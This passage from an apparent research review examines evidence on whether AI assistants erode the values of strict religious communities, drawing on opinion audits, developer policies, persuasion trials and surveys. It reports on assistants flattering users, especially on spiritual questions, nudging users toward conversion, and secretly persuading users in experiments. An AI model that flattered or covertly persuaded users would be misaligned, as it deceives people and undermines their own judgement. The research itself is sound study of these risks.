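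Audits of models' moral and political views mostly find opinions like those of educated Westerners. Wingate and colleagues summarise several, including a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and others, which found that models' opinions on American public issues were closest to those of young, liberal, college-educated Americans. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues asked models how people in dozens of countries judge matters such as divorce and euthanasia. The models' scores had less than a third of the variance of real survey answers. But the models tested were tiny and outdated, such as GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

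Assistants share a default manner of answering only in part. Another audit in Wingate and colleagues' summary, published in 2026, found that 19 models differed in ideology according to where their developers were based. In the conversion audit, about 15 percent of the variation in scores came from some models being more encouraging than others overall, and another 21 percent came from differences between models on particular religions. Buddhism, for instance, scored well with Gemini 3.1 Pro and badly with Grok 4.20. A user who disliked one assistant's view of Buddhism could therefore switch to another, but a Witness would find that all 20 models leaned the same way on their faith.

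### The developers' written policies

Anthropic trains its Claude models with the help of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character it wants them to have. The document says that good values do not mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". It asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", to care about their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. On contested questions, it asks Claude to give balanced information by default and generally keep its own opinions to itself.

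OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. CEFE-AI opens its slides with a line from the December 2025 version, which says an assistant's goal "is to assist humanity, not to shape it". OpenAI also asks its models to describe the main views on contested questions fairly, to pursue no agenda of their own, and to avoid flattering users.

Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in either company's document. They suspect that nobody at these companies decided to leave religion out of answers about grief or marriage, and that the omission emerged from training. A model that never raises religion cannot preach, so silence is one way to follow the policies. Wingate and colleagues reply that secularism is not necessarily neutral. In the interview, Wingate said he would settle for a written policy on religion he disagreed with, as long as somebody had thought about it.

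The conversion results are harder to reconcile with the policies. A model that encourages people to leave one faith more than another is even-handed only if the difference reflects facts about the two faiths. Models disagree widely about Buddhism, which suggests that such differences often do not reflect facts about the faiths.

Respect for autonomy creates a conflict that better training could not remove. An assistant that followed Anthropic's policy perfectly would help someone like Malki decide for herself whether and whom to marry. It would also help a young woman who had decided to let her parents choose. Malki's parents could still object, because in a community like theirs marriage is not only the individual's concern. Treating it as part of her "own life and purview" assumes that the decision is hers alone, which they would dispute.

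Other parts of the constitution could help strict communities. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to look for standards that a user would want it to meet but might not think to mention. A user who is evidently Haredi presumably wants a recipe to be kosher even if he doesn't say so. It is much harder to guess whether he also wants advice about his daughter's schooling to follow his rabbi's rulings.

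### When the assistant knows who is asking

A model is *steerable* to the extent that instructions or context can move its answers towards a particular set of values. Even a brief mention of religion can greatly change the wording of an answer. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to simulate 432 exchanges between a financial adviser and a client, each described as Christian, Muslim, Hindu or not religious. The client asked about buying shares, a house or life insurance. Only 12 to 18 percent of the answers were free of what the researchers count as religious bias. When adviser and client shared a faith, the answer almost always included religious language. Answers to clients with no religion often included language from the adviser's faith.

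Khan and colleagues regard this as a fault in financial advice. Together with the one answer in twelve from the consortium's AllFaith benchmark, their finding suggests that models leave religion out mainly because nobody has brought it up. The comparison is rough, since the questions were different and giving the adviser a religion invited religious language. Khan and colleagues also studied only how the advice was framed, not whether its substance changed, and an assistant that adds a blessing to the same recommendation has not adopted the client's norms.

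The Bnei Brak assistant argued for enlistment from Jewish law, which shows how far an answer's substance can differ from its religious wording. According to Deseret News, Wingate asked religious leaders in Athens whether a model will help a user identified as Buddhist to be the best Buddhist he can be, or will disregard his faith. The consortium plans to test personalised answers next, including whether an answer meant to be Jewish is a good Jewish answer.

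A community can try to steer an assistant by writing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, as the filter company in Bnei Brak did with little success. Ordinary users can steer an assistant without meaning to, because many models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why most models encouraged conversion, since the simulated user had said that they felt drawn to the new religion.

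Pure sycophancy would not favour the majority's norms. A sycophantic assistant would encourage both a Haredi man drawn to secular life and a secular man drawn to a yeshiva. Assistants would speed up movement in both directions and confirm contented members in what they already believe. The variety of values in the wider society might not fall at all.

Sycophancy probably hurts demanding norms more than easy ones. An agreeable assistant will let a user skip a fast, for example, but may not insist that he keep it. Wingate said in the interview that religion often tells people to repent, give more or make sacrifices, and that AI is "not especially good at asking you to do hard things". This effect adds to the imbalance that Henrich's theory implies.

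### What a single question with no history hides

In both of the consortium's audits, the researchers gave the models no background instructions and asked each question on its own. Wingate compares this to asking for help from a librarian who has never met you. He calls it a "very severe limitation" and says the consortium accepted it so that others could reproduce the tests. Most users see something different, because consumer apps add the company's own instructions to every conversation and many also draw on the user's earlier conversations. An assistant that has helped a woman plan Sabbath meals for a year may answer her question about marriage differently from one that knows nothing about her.

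A single answer also doesn't show how a conversation develops. Malki, for instance, did not start with her moral questions. An assistant may give a balanced first answer and then drift towards the user's view as she pushes back, or it may recommend a therapist at first and then suggest a rabbi as soon as the user mentions one. Both audits would record only the first answer.

The questions were in English, though a Hasid in Brooklyn might ask in Yiddish and a yeshiva student in Bnei Brak would ask in Hebrew. Models also change quickly. When Sinai and Synapses asked whether newer ones had improved, Wingate said several had come out but he had not yet rerun the tests.

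The conversion audit leaves out the pressure that people in strict communities face when they think of leaving. Israelsen and colleagues tested a version of their question in which the user's family would support any choice, but not one in which the family would cut off contact. An assistant might respond to such a threat by urging caution, by helping the user look for a way to stay on good terms with the family, or by treating the threat as another reason to leave. The published scores don't show which of these responses is most common.

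## Experiments on whether assistants change users' values

Experiments can address three separate questions that audits cannot: whether an assistant instructed to persuade can shift users' moral judgements, whether an ordinary assistant does so, and whether many people who use the same assistant end up with the same values. Researchers have a good deal of evidence on the first, a little on the second and almost none on the third.

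### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of moral persuasion. Fifty-three young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant spoke to a chatbot for five minutes, reading its replies on a screen, and then rated the behaviour again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, a second chatbot made small talk. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight behaviours once more.

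The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen direction if it was exactly 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 of the 47 people, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings in the small-talk rounds barely changed. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and grew.

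This design is prone to regression to the mean because ratings are partly noise. Someone who usually thinks a scenario deserves a 6 may once give it an 8, and will probably give a lower number next time even if nobody tries to persuade them. The chatbot argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, which is how they were likely to move anyway. Averaging the small-talk rounds together hides this problem, because high and low ratings drift in opposite directions and cancel out.

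Teng and colleagues respond to this in their supplement by splitting the small-talk ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below, and comparing each set with the matching persuaded ratings. Immediately after the chat, only the persuaded ratings had moved. This is a fair answer for the immediate effect, although the result for leniency was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

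The reply fails for the two-week effect because Teng and colleagues measure the later change from the rating after the chat, not from the first rating. By two weeks, the small-talk ratings that had started above 5 had fallen too, as regression predicts, while the persuaded ratings had stayed about where the chat left them. Teng and colleagues treat this contrast as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the effect shrinks if one group drops early and the other catches up later. Suppose, for illustration, that persuaded ratings go from 7.5 to 7.0 to 6.8, and small-talk ratings go from 7.5 to 7.4 to 6.9. The chat's effect is then 0.4 points at first and 0.1 points two weeks later. The right test would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups.

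The scenarios were also ones on which people's judgements were easy to shift. Teng and colleagues chose scenarios that a pilot group had rated near the middle of the scale, to leave room for movement. Only one, about a father who requires his son to become an airline pilot like him, comes close to the questions on which strict communities and their neighbours disagree. The experiment shows that a chatbot can shift a mild moral judgement for a few minutes, but it is poor evidence of lasting change.

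### How quickly persuasion fades

Much larger trials have tested persuasion on political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI competed with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI shifted opinions on British policy questions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for the debaters.

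AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while they wrote 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier trial by several of the same researchers, found that 36 to 42 percent of the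 effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the two trials are comparable, more than half the effect disappears within a month and most of the rest within a year.

A single conversation is therefore unlikely to explain why someone leaves a community years later. But a short-lived effect could matter a great deal if it coincides with a decision that is hard to reverse. For example, a few days of doubt could change whether an Amish teenager accepts baptism or a Hasidic woman accepts a match.

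### Writing assistants with a built-in bias

Many people use assistants for help with writing, and an assistant can influence their views while it helps. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

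Williams-Ceci and co-authors, including Mor Naaman from the earlier team, tested the same idea in 2026 with more than 2,500 people and more serious subjects, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Participants wrote short essays, some with a biased autocomplete tool that offered to finish their sentences. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the opinions of people who had the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without it. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, so the effect was not just people defending words they had already submitted. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers tried warning people about the bias, both beforehand and afterward, "and nothing helped,"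 Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

These experiments show that people can absorb a bias without noticing it, but the researchers introduced the bias themselves and measured opinions after a single piece of writing. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary models have a similar effect. They first showed that models express strongly partisan positions on particular topics, even when their views look moderate overall. They then randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. Models instructed to argue for one side shifted opinions by more than 10 points compared with the same models without such instructions. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the margin of error excluded even the smallest effect the researchers had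 decided in advance to count as meaningful.

So a slant that appears in an audit may never influence users. But the result may not extend to personal advice. Developers take care over balance on political questions because these are well known to be controversial. Whether to study or marry first may not look controversial outside a Haredi community, so an assistant could present only one side.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

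The best evidence on repeated, unprompted influence comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with common features such as web search and voice input, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others kept an unaltered assistant for the next eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

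Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the covert arguments, a shift that could easily be chance.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with a persuasive assistant had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested conversation topics for everyone, but 40 percent of those with a persuasive assistant still never saw a mention. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more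 openings received over twice as many arguments, yet changed their minds no more than others. Weekly surveys also showed no sign of an effect building up over time. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

If 95 percent of a community supports a norm and strength of support follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 standard deviations against the norm would lower support to 94.6 percent, and a shift of 0.36 would lower it to about 90 percent. This rough estimate assumes that members would move as far on a central norm as American voters did on an issue that most of those voters rarely think about. Members would probably move less.

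An ordinary assistant has no instructions to change anyone's mind, so it should have less influence on any one question than the assistant in this experiment. But its default behaviour affects every subject at once. Abortion came up in only 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3 percent, while everyday matters of money and work came up in 4.5 percent. A strict community's norms cover work, schooling, clothes, food and friendship, so an assistant has far more chances to influence them than to influence views on a single policy. And a member who asks whether to take a job wants advice, whereas hardly any of the voters had asked for an opinion on basic income.

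Experiments have yet to test whether a broad default slant changes users' values over months. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated conversations with four models over four weeks, could help researchers look for gradual change. But the participants discussed an assigned topic, such as climate change or anxiety about maths, instead of whatever was on their minds.

### More uniform writing

Most of the evidence that assistants make people more alike comes from what people write. In a 2025 experiment, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had Indian and American participants write about topics such as food while an AI offered suggestions. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reports that the Indians' essays became more like the Americans', with more generic or Western descriptions replacing details such as rituals,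 shared symbols and regional words.

Sourati and colleagues review many similar findings. People who brainstorm with ChatGPT produce more ideas, but the ideas are less varied. Writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become more uniform in style. The reviewers fear a loop in which models favour common ways of speaking and thinking, people adopt them, and later models learn from the result. Their evidence that people's opinions converge is much weaker. It relies on experiments such as Jakesch's, in which the researchers chose the bias, and the reviewers acknowledge a lack of studies that follow users over time. A related opinion piece by Yalda Daryani and others, described in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, argues that models favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. It also draws on existing studies rather than a new experiment.

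More uniform writing does not show that values have become more uniform. A woman who accepts a suggestion to replace the name of a festival dish with "a traditional meal" has written a blander sentence, but she may still cook the dish for the festival. People accept suggestions to save effort, or to suit a reader who would not know the dish. Amish shopkeepers similarly write to their customers in English but speak Pennsylvania Dutch at home. Values can also change while writing stays the same, as when a man who has stopped believing continues to write in fluent religious language.

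AI help can also mislead readers about what a writer thinks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from changes in the text. If members of a community read each other's letters and posts after an assistant has softened the wording, they might conclude that everyone else has become more moderate when nobody has.

Even a real change in values need not make people more alike. If an assistant moves every user's view by the same amount, the average changes but people differ from one another as much as before. Variety falls if people far from the assistant's position move further than people close to it. Suppose each user moves a fraction *k* of the way from their own position *x* to the assistant's position *a*. The new position is

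(1 − *k*)*x* + *ka*,

and the spread of views, measured by the standard deviation, shrinks by the fraction *k*. If everyone moves a tenth of the way, the spread shrinks by a tenth. The persuasion trials mainly report average movement towards positions that the researchers chose, which cannot distinguish the two cases. Teng's chatbot did push everyone towards the middle of the scale, but regression to the mean makes individual ratings move in the same way.

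Assistants could also influence people who never use them. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* quotes Sourati as saying that someone surrounded by people who all think and speak in one way would "feel a pressure to align with them". In a strict community, that pressure initially favours the community's norms, because most of the people around a member still hold them. It would work against the norms only after many of those people had changed.

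### Automation and robot preachers

An assistant might weaken religious commitment without mentioning religion. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, argue that people rely on religion partly for practical help, such as when they are ill or short of money, and that robots and AI seem to offer an alternative with almost supernatural powers. They support this with four studies of change over time and one experiment.

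The broadest study covers 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. In countries with many industrial robots, the share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3 percent per decade, after adjusting for wealth and other factors. It hardly changed in countries with few robots. A second study found a similar pattern across 110 American metropolitan areas. But industrial robots, unlike AI assistants, do not answer questions about religion, and places that install robots quickly may differ from other places in unmeasured ways.

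The other two studies followed individuals. In New Zealand, people whose jobs involved more exposure to AI were less likely to believe in God, and belief also fell slightly when the same person's exposure rose. However, the study measured AI exposure by how important computer programming was to a person's occupation, so a web developer in 2012 would have scored high without ever using anything like an assistant. In an Indonesian factory that was introducing AI, Jackson and colleagues found that workers with more exposure later reported less religious feeling and practice, after controlling for earlier religiosity. The study followed 238 workers for three weeks. It used different measures of religiosity at the start and the end, so it cannot directly show a decline.

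In the experiment, 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or another science, then rated how much each advance had raised or lowered their religious conviction. Those who read about AI gave lower ratings, and the difference was larger among religious people. These ratings show how people believed the news affected their faith, which may differ from its actual effect. Independent researchers do not seem to have replicated these studies yet.

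Robot preachers provide a more concrete test. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues surveyed 398 visitors leaving a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. Some had heard a sermon from Mindar, a robot that resembles the Buddhist deity of mercy, and others had heard a human preacher. Each visitor then received 1,000 yen and could donate some of it to the temple. Because visitors had not been randomly assigned to a preacher and the sermons differed, Jackson and colleagues ran a second study in a Taoist temple in Singapore, where they randomly assigned people to hear a robot or a human deliver the same sermon. A third study, conducted online, used written sermons that readers believed came from either a preacher or an AI program.

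In all three studies, people found the machine less credible and showed less religious commitment afterwards. The second and third studies are partial replications of the first, though by the same team. The results fit Henrich's theory that people learn costly beliefs from those who visibly live by them. They suggest that a community that replaced its teachers with an assistant might weaken its members' commitment.

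Yet AI was better than professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. The results probably differ because facts about what a pound will buy can persuade a donor whoever supplies them, while a sermon depends more on whether the preacher believes it. If so, an assistant could influence community members through practical information about jobs, health or family size, even if they would never accept it as a religious teacher.

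### Commitment, distrust and sanctions

None of these experiments tried to recruit members of a strict community, and few members can have taken part by chance. Velez and colleagues drew on registered voters, which rules out nearly all Jehovah's Witnesses, who do not vote. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week with an assistant, which few Amish could do. Teng and colleagues report nothing about their participants' religion. The visitors to the Kyoto temple were religious in a much looser sense, as many Japanese people take part in both Buddhist and Shinto practices without considering themselves loyal to either.

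Strong commitment might protect members, but the evidence is mixed. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when a model argued against their party. In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation may have had less effect on people with stronger views, though this depended on how the researchers analysed the data. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. Those people had usually given the policy little thought, and none of them had built a life around opposing it. A Hasid's view of marriage is connected to his family, his work and his hopes for his children, so to change it he would have to revise much more than one opinion.

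Distrust seems to help people resist an assistant's influence if it concerns whose side the assistant is on. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages suggesting that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it 28 percent less effective at correcting people's beliefs. General warnings about bias had no effect in Williams-Ceci's experiments. Rabbis and bishops may therefore have more success calling an assistant an outsider than calling it unreliable, especially as members can see that it is reliable on practical matters such as tax forms. Even so, the open conversation in the basic-income experiment changed many minds, although people rated it as far more biased and more obviously persuasive than ordinary small talk.

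None of this research involves social sanctions. A student who rates nepotism a 6 instead of an 8, or a voter who comes to support basic income, does not lose family or friends as a result. Members who leave a strict community can lose both, which would stop many from acting on a changed opinion. The relatives and friends who impose these sanctions also talk to the member every day, which may make a conversation's effect fade even faster than it did among British survey participants.

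But sanctions also make an assistant more attractive. Someone who would face serious consequences for raising a doubt with her mother or her rabbi has more reason to raise it with an assistant, and to keep going back. No experiment has observed what unpaid participants, free to choose their own topics, ask an assistant when asking anyone else would be dangerous.

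## Surveys of who asks assistants for moral guidance, and of children's use

How much assistants can influence a community depends partly on how many people ask them personal questions. The total number of users overstates that figure, because most users mainly look things up or get help with work.

### Adults who use assistants and adults who want advice

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Pew recruits its panel from a random sample of postal addresses, which makes its surveys more trustworthy than those that rely on volunteers. Forty-nine percent of adults said they used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and 24 percent used one every day. Only 10 percent of adults, or a fifth of chatbot users, said they ever used one "for emotional support or advice".

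Pew did not ask about moral advice, and its wording could make the number of people who seek such advice look too high or too low. The wording includes a man who wants cheering up after a bad day, but it may leave out a woman who asks whether to move her mother into a nursing home, if she thinks of that as looking for information.

A second survey suggests a similar figure. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classed 27 percent of 4,031 American internet users as "companion users" in May 2026. The label is broad, and two thirds of these people used AI for entertainment. Thirty-eight percent of companion users had sought personal advice from AI in the past six months, which is about 10 percent of all the internet users surveyed. Elon University (2026), which ran the poll, reports that 26 percent of companion users had used AI to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical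 beliefs, and 31 percent had used it for major family issues, such as whether to have children. These are about 7 and 8 percent of the internet users surveyed. The true figures may be higher, because the pollsters put these questions only to companion users.

Companies that run assistants can count conversations instead of relying on people's memories. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used software to classify about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. In about 6 percent, the user wanted to know what to do in their own life. Twelve percent of those requests concerned relationships, or 0.7 percent of all conversations. Ethics and spirituality had their own categories, but four other subjects made up 76 percent of the requests, so ethics and spirituality together made up at most 1.4 percent of all conversations.

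Anthropic's finding that 6 percent of conversations are requests for guidance is compatible with Pew's finding that a fifth of users seek support or advice. The share would be 6 percent if a fifth of users sought guidance in three of every ten conversations, or if every user did so in about one of every 17. Anthropic's definition is also narrow. It would include a yeshiva student's question about whether he should enlist, but not a question about what Jewish law says about enlistment.

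Perhaps few people ask assistants about faith, but Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality, compared with 9 percent of all requests for guidance. Another Claude model judged which conversations were sycophantic. Anthropic has since trained newer models to flatter users less.

According to Newsday, OpenAI says the share of ChatGPT messages in its "self-expression" category more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2026, to 9 percent. The category combines relationship advice with casual chat and personal reflection.

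The figures on moral and spiritual questions probably understate how much strict communities are exposed to assistants' guidance, because these communities' norms also cover work and health. More than half of the requests for guidance in Anthropic's data were about health or careers, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 20 percent of American adults had used chatbots for medical advice.

### Religious users

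The surveys and company data above do not show how use differs between religious groups. Pew uses its panel members' religion to weight the results, but the published tables divide people only by gender, race, age, income and party. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) divides users by age and by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine.

Barna, a company that studies American Christians, does break down its results by religious practice. Its *Practicing Christians are Adopting AI Rapidly* describes an online survey of 1,514 adults in November 2025. Forty-four percent of practising Christians said they used AI "often" or "very often" in their personal lives, compared with 31 percent of all adults and 29 percent of non-practising Christians. About a third of practising Christians had turned to AI for spiritual guidance or questions about the Bible in the past month,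 including people who only wanted to find a verse. Barna did the research with Gloo, which sells technology to churches, so both had a stake in the subject.

Thirty-four percent of practising Christians in the survey agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, compared with 27 percent of non-Christians, according to Christianity Daily. Non-Christians who agreed may simply have a low opinion of pastors. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 72 percent of practising Christians also worried about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders. In a separate survey of Protestant pastors, only 16 percent said they often used AI in their personal lives, so many may not realise how much their congregations rely on it.

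Zheng et al. asked about moral advice most directly: "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" Their 695 American respondents answered in March or September 2025, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". Respondents who were more religious reported seeking moral advice more often. But all the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they were used to being online. Well over half were Christian, and only eight were Jewish.

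Both sources suggest that religious Americans are at least as willing as others to consult AI, but this may not hold for members of strict communities. Most of these Christians break no church rule by asking ChatGPT about forgiveness, whereas a Hasid whose rabbis have forbidden AI would be disobeying them.

Some people may also be reluctant to admit using AI in this way. In a Pew survey of about 5,000 Americans in 2025, 73 percent said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, as Church Times (2025) reported.

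### Children and teenagers

Teenagers are more likely than adults to use chatbots, but most do not use them for advice. In a Pew survey from autumn 2025, 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports that 57 percent of teenagers used them to search for information and 54 percent for schoolwork. Sixteen percent used them for casual conversation, and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. That 12 percent is close to the figure for all adults and well below the roughly 20 percent that Pew found among adults under 30.

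New Kerala's *Israeli Teens Adopt AI Faster Than Schools Can Adapt, Survey Warns* (2026) reports that 52 percent of teenagers in a 2026 Israeli survey preferred chatbots for emotional support, citing anonymity and less fear of judgement. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the alternatives were. The survey also found that parents often underestimated how much their children used AI. These parents are less likely to respond with the extra teaching that the transmission model predicts.

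None of these figures covers home-schooled children or pupils at religious schools separately. Their use could differ a great deal, and not always in the way their parents intend. A religious school can keep assistants off its computers, but a mother who teaches five children at home has good reason to use an assistant to explain fractions to one of them. Some religious advice to parents is fairly permissive. In July 2026 Focus on the Family, a large evangelical ministry, recommended screen-free meals and teaching teenagers to question AI's answers, but did not tell parents to ban assistants, according to Christian Daily International's *'An AI neither understands nor feels'*.

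### The school moratoria in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States, both secular, went further that September. New York City banned AI learning tools for nearly 600,000 elementary and middle school pupils for the school year. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that the city also barred students of every age from using chatbots that offer emotional support. The city makes exceptions for some children in special education and some who are learning English. High school students may use a few approved tools in at most five classes per school.

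On the same day, Los Angeles announced that no student could use generative AI on the district's devices during the school year. Syracuse University's *Jing Lei Discusses AI Ban with Los Angeles Times* (2026) quotes a passage from the newspaper that links the decision to parents' concern about schools' reliance on technology.

Many outsiders agree with strict communities that restrict their children's use of AI, though often for different reasons. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, talked about children's data, children's growth and companies' profits, not about faith or morals. But New York still allows older students some access because AI will be part of their daily lives, much as the head of David's yeshiva accepts the internet for earning a living.

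The objections are similar too. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that richer children would learn to use AI anyway while poor ones fell behind. The club model predicts the same kind of loss for members of a community that bans a technology useful at work.

Neither policy stops a child from asking an assistant for advice on a phone at home, so both restrict schoolwork much more than private conversation. The policies also may not last. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after its release, then lifted the block and set up an office for AI policy.

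### Why strict communities hardly appear in the data

A random sample of 5,119 American adults would include about 20 Jehovah's Witnesses and about five Amish people, probably fewer because so many Amish are children. If half of the 20 Jehovah's Witnesses said they used chatbots, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points.

Real samples probably include even fewer. Pew's overall response rate, counting refusals and dropouts at each stage, is 3 percent. Ninety-six percent of its respondents answered online and the rest by telephone, all in English or Spanish. A Hasid who is most comfortable in Yiddish, or an Amish farmer who keeps his telephone in a shed, is unlikely to take part.

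Haredim are a much larger share of Israel's population, but polls there can miss them too. A 2026 survey with questions on AI, described by the news agency JNS, sampled 1,005 adult internet users and so left out every Haredi adult who is offline. Surveys designed for Haredim cover them better, but their results differ. The Israel Internet Association's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* reports that about 80 percent of 795 Haredim interviewed by telephone in 2022 said they used the internet in their daily lives. The Israel Democracy Institute's figure from about the same time, also reported by JNS, was 66 percent. If researchers cannot agree on how many Haredim go online, they will have even more trouble counting those who ask AI about marriage.

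Spiriton cites a headline in the Haredi press about a "resolute call" against AI by the Gur Hasidim, one of the largest Hasidic groups. Members therefore have reason to hide their AI use from interviewers, just as parents have reason to hide unfiltered internet access.

Researchers can partly get round this with a *list experiment*. They give half the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I drank coffee this morning", and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have asked an AI about something I would not ask my rabbi." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.2, about 20 percent have done so, though no one had to say so directly. But the method needs large samples. With 795 people, the margin of error would be roughly 14 percentage points either way.

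These problems distort the figures in opposite directions. Members who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology than their neighbours, so they make assistant use look more common than it is. Members who conceal their use make it look rarer.

The best figure on Haredi children's internet use predates ChatGPT. The Algemeiner's *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008* (2021) reported that 13 percent of Haredim under 18 used the internet, compared with 75 percent of other Jewish Israelis of that age, and that 88 percent of Haredi parents restricted their children's access. If those figures are still roughly right, most Haredi children will first use an assistant as young adults, when they are also deciding on marriage, study and work.

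### Whether use comes before doubt

Even a perfect count would not show whether assistants cause doubt or people who already have doubts turn to them. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the user would have asked instead. To find out, researchers would need to question the same children repeatedly, starting before most of them have access to an assistant.

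Suppose researchers measure each child's belief (*B*) and use of assistants (*U*) at 12 and again at 14. They then estimate two equations:

*B*₁₄ = *αB*₁₂ + *βU*₁₂

*U*₁₄ = *γU*₁₂ + *δB*₁₂

If *β* is negative, among children who believed equally strongly at 12, those who used assistants more believed less strongly at 14. If *δ* is negative, children with weaker belief at 12 later used assistants more. Both could be negative, in which case use and doubt would reinforce each other.

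A negative *β* would still not prove that assistants were responsible, because lenient parents may both allow phones early and ask less of their children in religion. Researchers could reduce this problem by following each child for longer and checking whether belief falls more after years of heavy use than after that child's other years. They could also look for differences in access that families did not choose. The school moratoria created some, but only for communities that use ordinary schools, as the Witnesses do, and the moratoria do not cover children's phones.

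The study would have to record belief, observance and deference to leaders separately, as well as whom the children consult besides an assistant. It would also have to continue until the children had decided whether to be baptised or marry within the community. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in retention from 90 to 85 percent, researchers would need about 700 users and 700 non-users. They would also have to keep track of those who left the community, who are the hardest to find.

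No published study appears to have done this. The National Study of Youth and Religion took place before assistants existed, and Velez and colleagues' experiment covered only adult voters and lasted only weeks. The quickest way to start would be to add questions about assistants to an existing study of young people that asks about religion. Such a study could cover children in many moderately religious families, but would probably include too few Amish or Haredi children to support conclusions about them.

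## Reports from inside Amish and Haredi communities

Ethnographers and journalists can talk to people whom surveys miss, but only to a few of them, so their reports are weak evidence of how common a practice or view is. The reports are better evidence of how a community makes a rule about a new device, who breaks it, and how the leaders respond. Both the Amish and the Haredim had argued about telephones and computers for decades before AI assistants arrived.

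### How Amish congregations decide what to allow

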